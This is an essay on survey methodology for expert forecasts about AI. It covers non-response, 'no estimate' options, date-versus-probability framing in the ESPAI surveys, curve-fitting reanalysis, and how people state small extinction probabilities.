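ESPAI respondents leave few questions blank. In 2023, an average of 96 percent answered each question, excluding questions about themselves, free-text questions and questions that only some people got because of an earlier answer. Among the questions counted, the lowest figure was 90 percent, for the number of years until AI can do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents know that job better than any other, so those who skipped the question probably knew enough about the work. They may have thought that nobody could predict when AI would be able to do it.

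AI Impacts correctly argues from these figures that skipped questions can't have biased the results much. As a worst case, it supposes that the least concerned 5 percent of respondents never reached the end of the survey, and that the least concerned 5 percent of the rest skipped the second set of extinction questions. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5 percent.

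Some of the 96 percent of respondents who answered may not have had an estimate. If the questionnaire doesn't let people say they have no idea, most of those people will probably enter a number, and a worst-case calculation about blanks won't account for them. Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment shows how far the response rate can exceed the share of respondents who have an estimate. But ESPAI's respondents skipped about 80 times as often as the people in that experiment, so they seem more willing to leave a question blank. To find out how many would choose "no estimate", AI Impacts would have to offer it to a random half of the sample.

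Outsiders can also mistake a question that someone never saw for one that she skipped. In 2023, AI Impacts assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question. About a quarter of respondents answered the version about extinction or severe disempowerment within the next 100 years. Critics could easily conclude that the rest had refused, although 95 percent of respondents answered one of the three versions. A data file should therefore use different codes for "not shown", "shown but left blank" and "no estimate".

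*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, by contrast, offered "don't know" on almost all questions. For averages and regressions, Zhang and colleagues replaced both "don't know" and blank answers with the weighted average of the other respondents' answers. If more than 10 percent of a variable's values were "don't know" or blank, they added a second variable that marked these respondents, so that a regression could show whether they differed from the rest. In experiments that compared wordings, they also checked whether one wording produced more "don't know" answers than another.

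These are sensible precautions, and Zhang and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the treatment that gave the most interesting result. But the recoding doesn't distinguish a blank from a "don't know." It assigns the average opinion both to someone who ran out of time and to someone who thinks the question has no answer.

### Four ways to analyse the 20 answers

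In the running example, 48 researchers chose "higher", 24 "about the same", 8 "lower" and 20 "no estimate". An analyst can treat the 20 "no estimate" answers in four ways.

| Treatment | "Higher" | Balance | Assumption about the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60 percent | +50 | They would have answered like the other 80 |
| Replace them with the mean | No new shares | +50 | Each holds the average view of the other 80 |
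| Calculate bounds | 48 to 68 percent | +20 to +60 | Each has a view, which could be anything |
| Report them separately | 48 percent, beside 20 percent "no estimate" | +40 | "No estimate" is a real answer |

Leaving out the 20 people who gave no estimate makes the share 48 out of 80, or 60 percent. That figure correctly describes the researchers who gave a direction. It describes all 100 only if the other 20 have unstated views that split the same way (60, 30 and 10 percent), which is doubtful if they declined because they know less or see the evidence as more balanced.

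Dropping no-estimate answers can also create a trend where there isn't one. Suppose the designer repeats the survey a year later, and 10 of the 20 people who gave no estimate now answer "about the same" while everyone else answers as before. "Higher" falls from 60 to 53 percent of those who gave a direction (48 of 90), although the same 48 people chose it both times.

To replace the missing answers with a mean, the analyst first has to score the answers. If "higher" counts as 1, "about the same" as 0 and "lower" as -1, the average of the 80 answers is 0.5, which is equivalent to a balance of +50. Giving each of the other 20 people a score of 0.5 leaves the average unchanged. But the scores now vary less and there seem to be 100 of them instead of 80, so the usual 95 percent margin of error shrinks from about 15 to 12 points of balance, even though the survey contains no new information.

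The replacement also makes groups look more alike. Suppose half of the sample works at universities and half at companies, and 10 people in each half gave no estimate. If the balance among those who gave a direction is +70 at universities and +30 at companies, the gap is 40 points. Replacing the missing answers with the overall average changes the balances to +66 and +34, which narrows the gap to 32 points. The method is convenient when a regression needs a value for every person, but designers shouldn't use it for published shares.

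Bounds show the lowest and highest share an answer could have, depending on what the 20 people think. "Higher" would be 48 percent of the sample if none of them privately expects a rise and 68 percent if all of them do. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of missing answers, here 20 points, so a survey of 2,000 people with the same percentages would have much less sampling error but the same bounds.

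Some conclusions hold even when the bounds are wide. "Higher" is the most common view whatever the 20 people think, because "about the same" can reach only 44 percent. The balance is also positive in every case. But it is not certain that a majority expects a rise, since that would require at least 3 of the 20 to lean that way. A designer can report this condition and let readers judge whether it is plausible.

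With numeric answers, bounds work well for a median but badly for a mean. Omni doesn't report how many people in the Svenska Dagbladet survey thought too little was known. Suppose it was 15 of the 50, and the other 35 gave numbers with a mean of 15 percent. If the 15 could hold any view from 0 to 100 percent, the mean for all 50 could be anywhere from 10.5 to 40.5 percent. The median would lie between the 10th and 26th of the 35 numbers, ranked by size. The three professors who gave 60 to 80 percent would not affect that range, because their answers are presumably at the top of the list.

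All of these calculations assume that people who decline have a forecast they aren't sharing. If the roboticist has no view, there is no forecast to fill in, and "no estimate" describes her answer best. It is therefore usually best to report "no estimate" as a separate result. The write-up could say, "Of 100 researchers, 48 expected more recorded incidents, 24 about the same number and 8 fewer, and 20 gave no estimate." Readers can calculate the 60 percent and the bounds from these four counts, which the 60 percent alone would not reveal.

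Reporting no-estimate answers separately can also overstate how many researchers lack an expectation, because several of the 20 may have chosen that answer just to finish quickly. The analyst can correct for this only by finding out why they chose it.

### Wording the option and asking for the reason

"No estimate" is a better answer option for a forecast than "not sure" or "don't know". Nobody knows for sure how many incidents the database will list for 2027, so a careful researcher who gives "higher" a 70 percent chance could honestly choose either of those, and the survey would lose a useful forecast. An instruction can also set the threshold for choosing "no estimate": "A rough expectation is enough. Choose 'no estimate' only if you have no view about which answer is most likely, or would not want us to record one."

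Alternatively, the designer can first ask a filter question, such as "Do you have an expectation about this?", and ask for a direction only if the answer is yes. This makes it more acceptable to have no view. But answering "no" also shortens the questionnaire, and some respondents will notice this after two or three such questions. Putting "no estimate" in the same list as the forecasts removes this incentive.

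Everyone who chooses "no estimate" should then see a short follow-up:

"What is the main reason?"

- I don't know enough about this subject
- The question is unclear to me
- I see reasons for a rise and for a fall, and they balance
- I would need more time than I want to spend
- I don't think anyone can make a defensible estimate
- Another reason (please state)

The follow-up takes about as long as giving a direction, so choosing "no estimate" no longer saves effort. A designer should vary the order of the first five reasons, because few people will read them all with equal care. People may still under-report the fourth reason, since they don't like to admit being in a hurry.

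Suppose 8 of the 20 say they don't know enough, 3 that the question is unclear, 4 that the reasons on each side balance, 2 that they would need more time, and 3 that nobody can estimate this. The 3 who found the question unclear and the 2 who lacked time may well have views that another version of the survey would have recorded. If the analyst applies bounds only to these 5, the share answering "higher" is between 48 and 53 percent of the sample, instead of between 48 and 68 percent with all 20. The 4 who said the reasons balance could answer a follow-up question about probabilities. If 15 people had found the question unclear, the designer should rewrite it before publishing any results.

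Survey designers can also ask, "If you had to choose, which would it be?" This gets a direction from people who lean one way, but also from people who are guessing. The analyst should report these answers separately from the original 80, so that readers can see that 48 researchers expected a rise and, for example, another 9 leaned that way when pressed.

A follow-up for "no estimate" misses people who gave a number without having an estimate. To reach them, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next 10 years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. They hypothesized that answers of 50 percent would reflect not knowing more often than other answers did. An AI survey could ask the same thing after a probability question, or ask people who ticked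 "about the same" whether they expect a count close to 362 or have no particular expectation. The designer should ask everyone the follow-up, because respondents who see it only after typing 50 may conclude that 50 was wrong and change it.

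## Asking for dates and probabilities

Many questions about AI are about an event that hasn't happened yet. Nearly everyone who expects the event will agree on the direction, so it is more useful to ask when they expect it. A designer can name some years and ask how likely the event is by each, or name some probabilities and ask by what year the event reaches each one. In ESPAI, the choice between these two formats moved the result by 17 years.

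### One curve, two ways to ask about it

ESPAI's main timing question is about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) adds "Think feasibility, not adoption" and tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents then see one of two versions:

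- Fixed-years: "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10 years, in 20 years and in 40 years?
- Fixed-probabilities: "How many years until you expect" a 10 percent, a 50 percent and a 90 percent probability of HLMI existing?

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical. Each respondent gets one version throughout the survey to limit confusion.

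Both versions ask for points on the same curve, the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Someone who says the probability will reach 50 percent in 20 years must also think there is a 50 percent chance of the event happening within 20 years. If her answers to the two versions conflict, at least one of them doesn't match her beliefs, or she had no settled belief to report.

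The incident count needs a small change to fit this format. A yearly total can pass 800 and drop back again, so "How likely is it that the total is above 800 in 2030?" has no cumulative curve. The survey can instead ask "By what year will the database first have listed at least 800 incidents for a single year?", which does have one.

### How far apart the two versions are

AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups' views should differ only by chance, and their median answers can be compared directly. If half of the people asked for dates say the probability will reach 50 percent within 20 years, about half of the people asked for probabilities should give at least 50 percent for 20 years.

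Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in 2024, lists the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10 percent chance, 20 years for 50 percent and 50 years for 90 percent. The table compares the curve through those three points with the fixed-years group's answers.

| Years from 2023 | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | Median answer in the fixed-years group |
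|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 25 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| 40 | About 80 percent | 50 percent |

Only the 20-year row compares two actual answers. The other two rows depend on a smooth curve drawn between the points, but any reasonable curve gives similar results.

Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers into a single curve. They found that the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50 percent chance in 17 years (2040) and the fixed-years group in 34 years (2057). Fixed-years questions also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports only dates that combine both versions.

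The effect is larger than the 2023 survey's best-known result, a fall in the combined date from 2060 to 2047. Switching versions between rounds could therefore produce a bigger trend without anyone changing their mind. ESPAI kept both versions in both rounds, so its trend doesn't have this problem. Even in the group that gave later dates, the 2023 estimate was 34 years, less than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

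The effect also appears for nearer, more concrete events. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50 percent chance that the job of retail salesperson would be fully automated by 2043. About 85 percent of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date when that chance would reach 50 percent.

Nobody has shown why this happens. A blank for "years" may imply that the event will come, so a sceptic enters a large number where she would otherwise have entered a low probability. People may also be reluctant to give high percentages for anything uncertain. Or respondents may take the years on the form as a hint about what is reasonable. A designer could test this last explanation by showing 5, 10 and 20 years to one random group and 20, 40 and 80 to another. If the two groups' answers for 20 years differ, the list is influencing them.

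### AI subjective experience and the problem of "never"

The two versions don't always produce such clearly different answers. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Each respondent saw either fixed dates or fixed probabilities.

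| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the points where the curves reached 50 percent. They found no significant difference between the versions (p = 0.88).

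This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the fixed-dates version asked about no dates between 2034 and 2100. For many people, the 50 percent point therefore depends on the shape of the curve fitted across those 66 years. For later dates, the answers clearly conflict. The median member of the public gave a 60 percent chance by 2100 in the fixed-dates version, but in the other version gave 2075 as the year by which the chance would reach 90 percent.

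Part of the conflict probably comes from people who think AI systems may never have subjective experience. The fixed-probabilities version didn't let respondents choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates earlier and less reliable. They also asked for the probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Researchers gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 29 percent, while the public gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 37 percent.

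Given those answers, many people can't consistently answer the 90 percent question. Anyone who puts "never" at 25 percent can't give more than 75 percent by any date. About half of the public put "never" at 25 percent or higher, but the survey still asked them for a year.

ESPAI respondents type their own numbers, and some typed "never" or "infinity". In 2023, AI Impacts replaced such answers with 100,000,000 years, which is harmless for a median but makes a mean useless. The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years when asked when all occupations would have a 50 percent chance of being automatable. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce a mean that large.

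The separate question is the better solution, and it works best when it comes first. If a respondent gives a 70 percent chance that the event ever happens, the form can show the questions about her 10 and 50 percent years and skip the one about her 90 percent year.

### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI also asks about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better should also be able to do every occupation better. But in every round, respondents have put full automation of labor decades after HLMI.

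| Round | 50 percent chance for every task | 50 percent chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The fixed-years version lists 40 years for tasks but 50 for occupations, because of an old mistake that AI Impacts has kept for consistency. This mismatch can't explain the gap between the answers for tasks and occupations, which is just as clear in the fixed-probabilities version, where the three blanks have equivalent wording. In that version, the median answer for when the probability would reach 50 percent was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

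Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and according to Portfolio it was still unclear after the 2024 round. There are several possible explanations.

Respondents may interpret the definitions differently. "Task" may make them think of writing a report or folding a shirt, whereas "occupation" also brings to mind responsibility, trust and dealing with the unexpected. Some may also answer based on what employers will let machines do rather than what machines could do. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation estimate as requiring "economic deployment", although both questions tell respondents to ignore adoption. Respondents, who have 16 minutes to complete the survey, could read it the same way.

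Another difference is that only the task question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so people who fear a war or a long slump might give later dates for occupations. But on the combined curve for tasks, the probability reaches 80 percent in about 2110. Disruption alone could delay the 50 percent point for occupations until then only if respondents saw a large chance, nearly 40 percent, that it would prevent automation before 2110 (0.8 × 0.62 is about 0.5).

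The steps before the final question seem more promising. People who get the task question go straight to HLMI. People who get the occupation question first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they think will be among the last to become automatable, and give dates for that, before they reach full automation. They now have a hard case in mind, and to be consistent, they must give a date for full automation at least as late as the one for that occupation. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

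The request for a last occupation can't be the full explanation, though. Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 results puts the 50 percent dates for surgeons and AI researchers after the date for every task, even though the survey asks about those jobs before it requests a last occupation. The date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, a single task from another part of the survey, also falls after the date for every task. Specific hard cases seem to get later dates than a general category that contains them, which suggests that the task question may get early answers because nothing in it prompts people to think of the hardest tasks.

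ESPAI's third way of estimating the date is to ask respondents how far their own research area has progressed towards human-level ability since they joined it, and to extend that pace into the future. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. Grace and colleagues treat this projection as very rough, since nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before AI can do everything.

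A split ballot could separate these explanations. The designer would vary whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, whether it includes the assumption about disruption, and whether the preliminary steps come first, which makes eight versions. About 2,490 people answered one of the two questions in 2023, so a sample of that size would give each version roughly 310. Each comparison could still use the full sample, for example by comparing the roughly 1,245 people who went through the preliminary steps with everyone who didn't. The order is responsible if the late dates appear with the preliminary steps under either wording, and the definition is responsible if they appear with the occupation wording whether or not the steps come first.

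It would also help to ask some people both questions. Those who give a later date for occupations could then explain what work would be left for humans once machines do every task better. ESPAI already has an optional box where respondents can say how they interpreted the question, and those comments may contain part of the answer.

AI Impacts keeps its questions almost unchanged so that it can compare rounds, and it keeps every version because earlier answers differed between versions. This is sensible, but each new round measures the gap between versions again without explaining it. Giving the experimental versions to a tenth of the sample would keep the rounds comparable.

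### From three answers to one curve

The dates in the last table are not anyone's answer. Grace and colleagues calculated the 2023 ones in three steps.

First they fitted a curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative and may have a long tail of high values. Two numbers define each curve, a shape and a scale. Take a respondent who gives the median answers from the fixed-probabilities group, namely 5, 20 and 50 years. If F(t) is the curve's probability that HLMI exists within t years, the fit looks for the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

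(F(5) - 0.10)² + (F(20) - 0.50)² + (F(50) - 0.90)²

A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.6 years come close to her answers. That curve gives 10 percent at 5 years, 51 percent at 20 and 89 percent at 50. It also gives probabilities for years she wasn't asked about, such as 25 percent at 10 years and 81 percent at 40. Researchers can then combine her answers with those of people who saw the fixed-years version.

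Next they averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose there are only two other respondents, an enthusiast and a sceptic.

| Years from now | Our respondent | Enthusiast | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 60% | 0% | 28% | 25% |
| 20 | 51% | 90% | 2% | 48% | 51% |
| 40 | 81% | 99% | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| 80 | 98% | 100% | 30% | 76% | 98% |

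Finally, they find the year in which the mean curve crosses 50 percent. For these three people it is about 22 years away, and for ESPAI's 1,714 respondents in 2023 it was 24 years away, in 2047. The 2047 date is the 50 percent point of an average curve, though articles often call it the median expert's forecast.

The difference matters more at other points on the curve. In the invented example, the mean takes more than 80 years to reach 80 percent because the sceptic lowers it, while the median takes about 40. A minority can also raise the mean. In ESPAI, the mean curve for all occupations reached 10 percent in 2037, although the median person in the fixed-probabilities group didn't expect a 10 percent chance until 2063.

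AI Impacts first cleaned the data, removing 568 of the 17,793 sets of answers about milestones because they were incomplete and 555 because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible. It also corrected answers in which people had typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski's first criticism is that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't be relied on to pass through three points. It happened to fit our respondent's answers, but in one of Adamczewski's examples the respondent gave a 90 percent chance by 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The curve therefore reduced the chance of it taking longer than 150 years from 10 percent to 0.02 percent.

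He blames the squared errors for the worst cases. They treat a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, though moving from 94 to 99 percent is a much bigger change of belief than moving from 50 to 55. The fit can then match two points exactly and ignore the third. He recommends the log loss, which penalizes errors near 0 and 100 percent more heavily:

-Σ [p log(q) + (1 - p) log(1 - q)]

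Here p is the respondent's probability at each point and q is the curve's. He thinks flexible curves that pass through all three points are even better.

These criticisms are correct but make little difference to the overall result. He informally estimates that minimizing squared error gives extremely bad fits for more than 15 percent of respondents, yet the combined curve hardly changes when he uses a different fitting method. The choice of mean or median and the choice of question both matter much more.

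| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle row comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the old method, which gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116. The year 2843 results from averaging respondents' probabilities. If a fifth of respondents think automation will almost certainly never happen, the mean can't rise much above 80 percent, even if everyone else is certain it will happen.

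He prefers the version in the last row, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities for each year or of the years for each probability. Averaging the years does not work because some people give answers like "never".

Neither the median nor the mean describes a sharply divided group well. Adamczewski found that opinions on occupations for the years 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0 percent and one near 100. When a group splits like that, the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few people change sides. This produces a steep curve that looks like confidence but comes from disagreement. The mean would stay near 50 percent, a view that few respondents hold.

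He also pools the task and occupation answers with equal weight, arguing that readers will remember only one number anyway. He checked 20 articles that cite the survey, and seven gave a date for full automation. Six of these gave only the task date, and one gave both. He adds that the earlier analyses already pool fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree with each other.

This is a fair point about how people use the survey, and 2047 alone does give a one-sided impression. But until someone has explained the gap, it is safer to publish both dates side by side than to pool them. The two versions of the timing question are certainly about the same event, but respondents may not think the questions about tasks and occupations are. The pooled date of 2073 is also more than 25 years from the result of either question.

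Adamczewski's advice on presentation is more convincing. Earlier charts showed a 95 percent confidence interval around the mean curve. With so many respondents, this band is narrow, and a casual reader could mistake it for agreement among experts. He instead shows the range that contains the middle half of respondents, and recommends reporting it alongside the 20 and 80 percent dates, 2048 and 2103. The middle half gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent for 2103.

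AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends a report and its open-source code, which readers can use to apply other methods to the same answers.

### Timing, confidence and inconsistency

Timing is the most obvious thing that these questions record and directional questions can't. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three groups would presumably have said yes if asked only whether AI would be able to handle longer tasks in future.

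A single date doesn't show how sure someone is, so ESPAI asks for three points. Suppose one respondent gives 15, 20 and 25 years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and another gives 2, 20 and 100. Their 50 percent dates are the same. But the first sees less than a 10 percent chance within a decade, so a government that trusts her has time to prepare. The second sees a 10 percent chance within two years and a 10 percent chance that it will take more than a century.

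Asking about three points can also expose answers that make no sense. In the 2023 ESPAI, 206 people gave probabilities that fell as the years went on. Some of them may have thought they had to divide 100 percent between the periods, answering, for example, 20, 30 and 50 percent to one question and 50, 30 and 20 percent to another. AI Impacts therefore also removed answers that added up to 100 percent if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. If these people had ticked "higher" on a directional question instead, the problem would not have shown.

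The disagreement between versions is harder to detect because each person's answers can be consistent within the version she saw. It shows up only if researchers split the sample between the versions and publish each half's results separately. For the incident question, half the sample could give the probability that the database will have listed 800 incidents for a single year by 2027, by 2029 and by 2032. The other half could give the years by which that probability reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. If the two halves put the 50 percent point in 2028 and 2031, the report should give both years, because an average would hide the three-year difference caused by the wording.

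## Asking about small probabilities and using ranges

ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions use 10, 50 and 90 percent, which most people can tell apart. But the probability of an AI catastrophe might be 10 percent, 1 percent or one in a million, and a box for a number from 0 to 100 is poorly suited to very small probabilities. Respondents who type whole numbers have 98 answers for probabilities from 2 to 99 percent, but only 0 and 1 for anything lower. This leaves them few ways to express large differences, since 1 percent is 10,000 times as large as one in a million, whereas 99 percent is only 99 times as large as 1 percent.

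### What a rounded answer can mean

Many people prefer 1, 5, 10 and 50 to other whole numbers. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of future events. Researchers had usually taken such answers at face value, but Manski and Molinari treat each one as an interval and use the person's other answers to judge its width. If all of a person's answers are multiples of 25, a 50 means 37.5 to 62.5 percent. If they are all multiples of 5, it means 47.5 to 52.5 percent, and if they include numbers like 37 and 82, it means 49.5 to 50.5 percent.

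If a respondent rounds to multiples of 5, an answer of 5 percent could mean anything from 2.5 to 7.5 percent. That interval is as wide as the one around 50 percent, but its upper end is three times its lower end. An answer of 1 percent is harder to interpret. Ordinary rounding would put it between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, but a respondent who thinks the risk is one in a million may also answer 1 because 0 looks like "impossible".

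Suppose ten researchers give the probability of some catastrophe as 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 50 percent. At face value, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 8.9 percent. If each 1 can mean anything from 0 to 1.5, each 5 anything from 2.5 to 7.5, each 10 anything from 5 to 15, and the 50 anything from 45 to 55, the median could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 percent and the mean from about 6 to 11 percent. Changing both 1s to 0 lowers the mean only to 8.7 percent, so the doubt about them hardly matters here, though it would matter a great deal in a group whose typical answer is 1.

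People seem to take more care with small numbers. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that about half of the respondents in the same study gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while about 5 percent did the reverse. Each person's rounding habits were also quite stable between waves, which supports using a respondent's other answers to interpret an answer of 5. But finer answers near zero can still be far too coarse for risks well below 1 percent.

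### The "1 in X" experiment

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and his colleagues published the results in 2023, along with a survey of the public. He describes the survey in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

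The institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform for paid survey participants, and asked them about the same risks. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then surveyed the same group again, giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events and their probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and having them answer in the form "1 in X".

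| Median probability by 2100 | Human extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (AI experts in the last column) | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, shown examples and asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

For extinction from any cause, the public's median fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The difference is enormous in a cost-benefit analysis. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

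The experiment can't show what caused the fall, because the examples and the answer format changed together. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about the cause. One thought the format was enough, since people usually associate odds such as "one in a million" with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another expected the examples to matter more, and proposed giving one group percentages with very rare examples and another group "1 in X" with ordinary ones, such as a coin flip or a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. Adding the two remaining combinations would separate the effects completely. New respondents would also be better, because people who see a question a second time, now with a list of rare events, may conclude that their first answer was too high.

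Some evidence suggests that the answer form matters by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5 percent" as less risky than "1 in 20". This finding is about how people read risks rather than how they state them, but someone who wants to express "very unlikely" may feel that 0.1 percent is low enough, whereas "1 in 1,000" still sounds like a lot.

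In a later test, the institute removed the rarest example from the list, and several people chose the rarest one left. Karger thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. In either case, their numbers depended on the list, so an estimate of 1 in 30 million is no more trustworthy than one of 2 percent.

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the new form lowered the AI experts' median of 3 percent by four orders of magnitude instead of six, the result would be about 1 in 330,000.

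Experts in other fields can also have trouble with small probabilities. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the journalist asked whether she meant the chance was zero, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, that it was not zero, but maybe 15 percent.

Researchers can test which form is better by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. After a few hundred people had taken part, some forms seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger was not yet sure that the difference would persist.

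### Does 5 percent really mean 5 percent?

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ to doubt that the AI researchers' 5 percent would fall to something like 1 in 15 million, as the public's 5 percent can. Someone who believes 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5. It would also be odd if nearly all the 5s stood for tiny numbers while the many answers of 10 or more were sincere. Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers. If seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those researchers' estimates should have fallen by now. She also knows of only one observation of the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

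Grace is right that rounding can't turn 0.0001 percent into 5. But the public in the experiment also gave a median of 5 percent, and half of the same group later answered 1 in 15 million or less. So people can answer 5 percent and still give a minuscule number when asked differently. Probably many of them had only a vague belief, such as "unlikely", and chose a number that is normal for each question format, in which case neither number is what they really meant.

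Her argument about researchers who have thought a lot is weaker than it looks, because people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it, and thinking about AI doesn't necessarily involve comparing its risk with the risk from lightning. The last argument is the strongest, especially since the test with the shortened list showed that some of the low answers came from the examples. ESPAI's median is therefore good evidence that around half of AI researchers won't call the risk negligible when asked for a percentage. It is much weaker evidence to use in a calculation that depends on whether the risk is 5 percent or 0.05 percent.

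Switching all catastrophe questions to "1 in X" would create new problems. A larger X means a smaller risk, which is easy to get wrong. Averaging the Xs also doesn't give the average risk. If one person answers 1 in 10 and another 1 in a million, the average X is about 500,000, but the average probability is 5 percent, or 1 in 20. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, and recommends giving a number in more than one format. An online form could follow this advice by letting people type a percentage with decimals and showing it back as a frequency, so that someone who typed 0.01 would see "100 in a million".

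### ESPAI's three extinction questions

ESPAI tests a different kind of sensitivity by giving each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, all answered with a percentage. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023.

| What causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
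| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second version should not get a higher answer than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. In 2022 its median was also 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first, though only about 150 people answered each version. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. But the medians exaggerate the difference. In 2023 the shares of respondents who answered at least 10 percent were only 4 percentage points apart, which could be chance.

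Rounding explains the exaggeration. Few people answer 6, 7, 8 or 9 percent, so the median stays near 5 percent when slightly less than half of respondents answer 10 or more, and jumps to 10 when slightly more than half do. Rounding can also exaggerate changes over time. The first version's median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but across all three versions the share of respondents answering at least 10 percent rose only from about 47 percent to 51. It would therefore be misleading to report that researchers' estimates had doubled.

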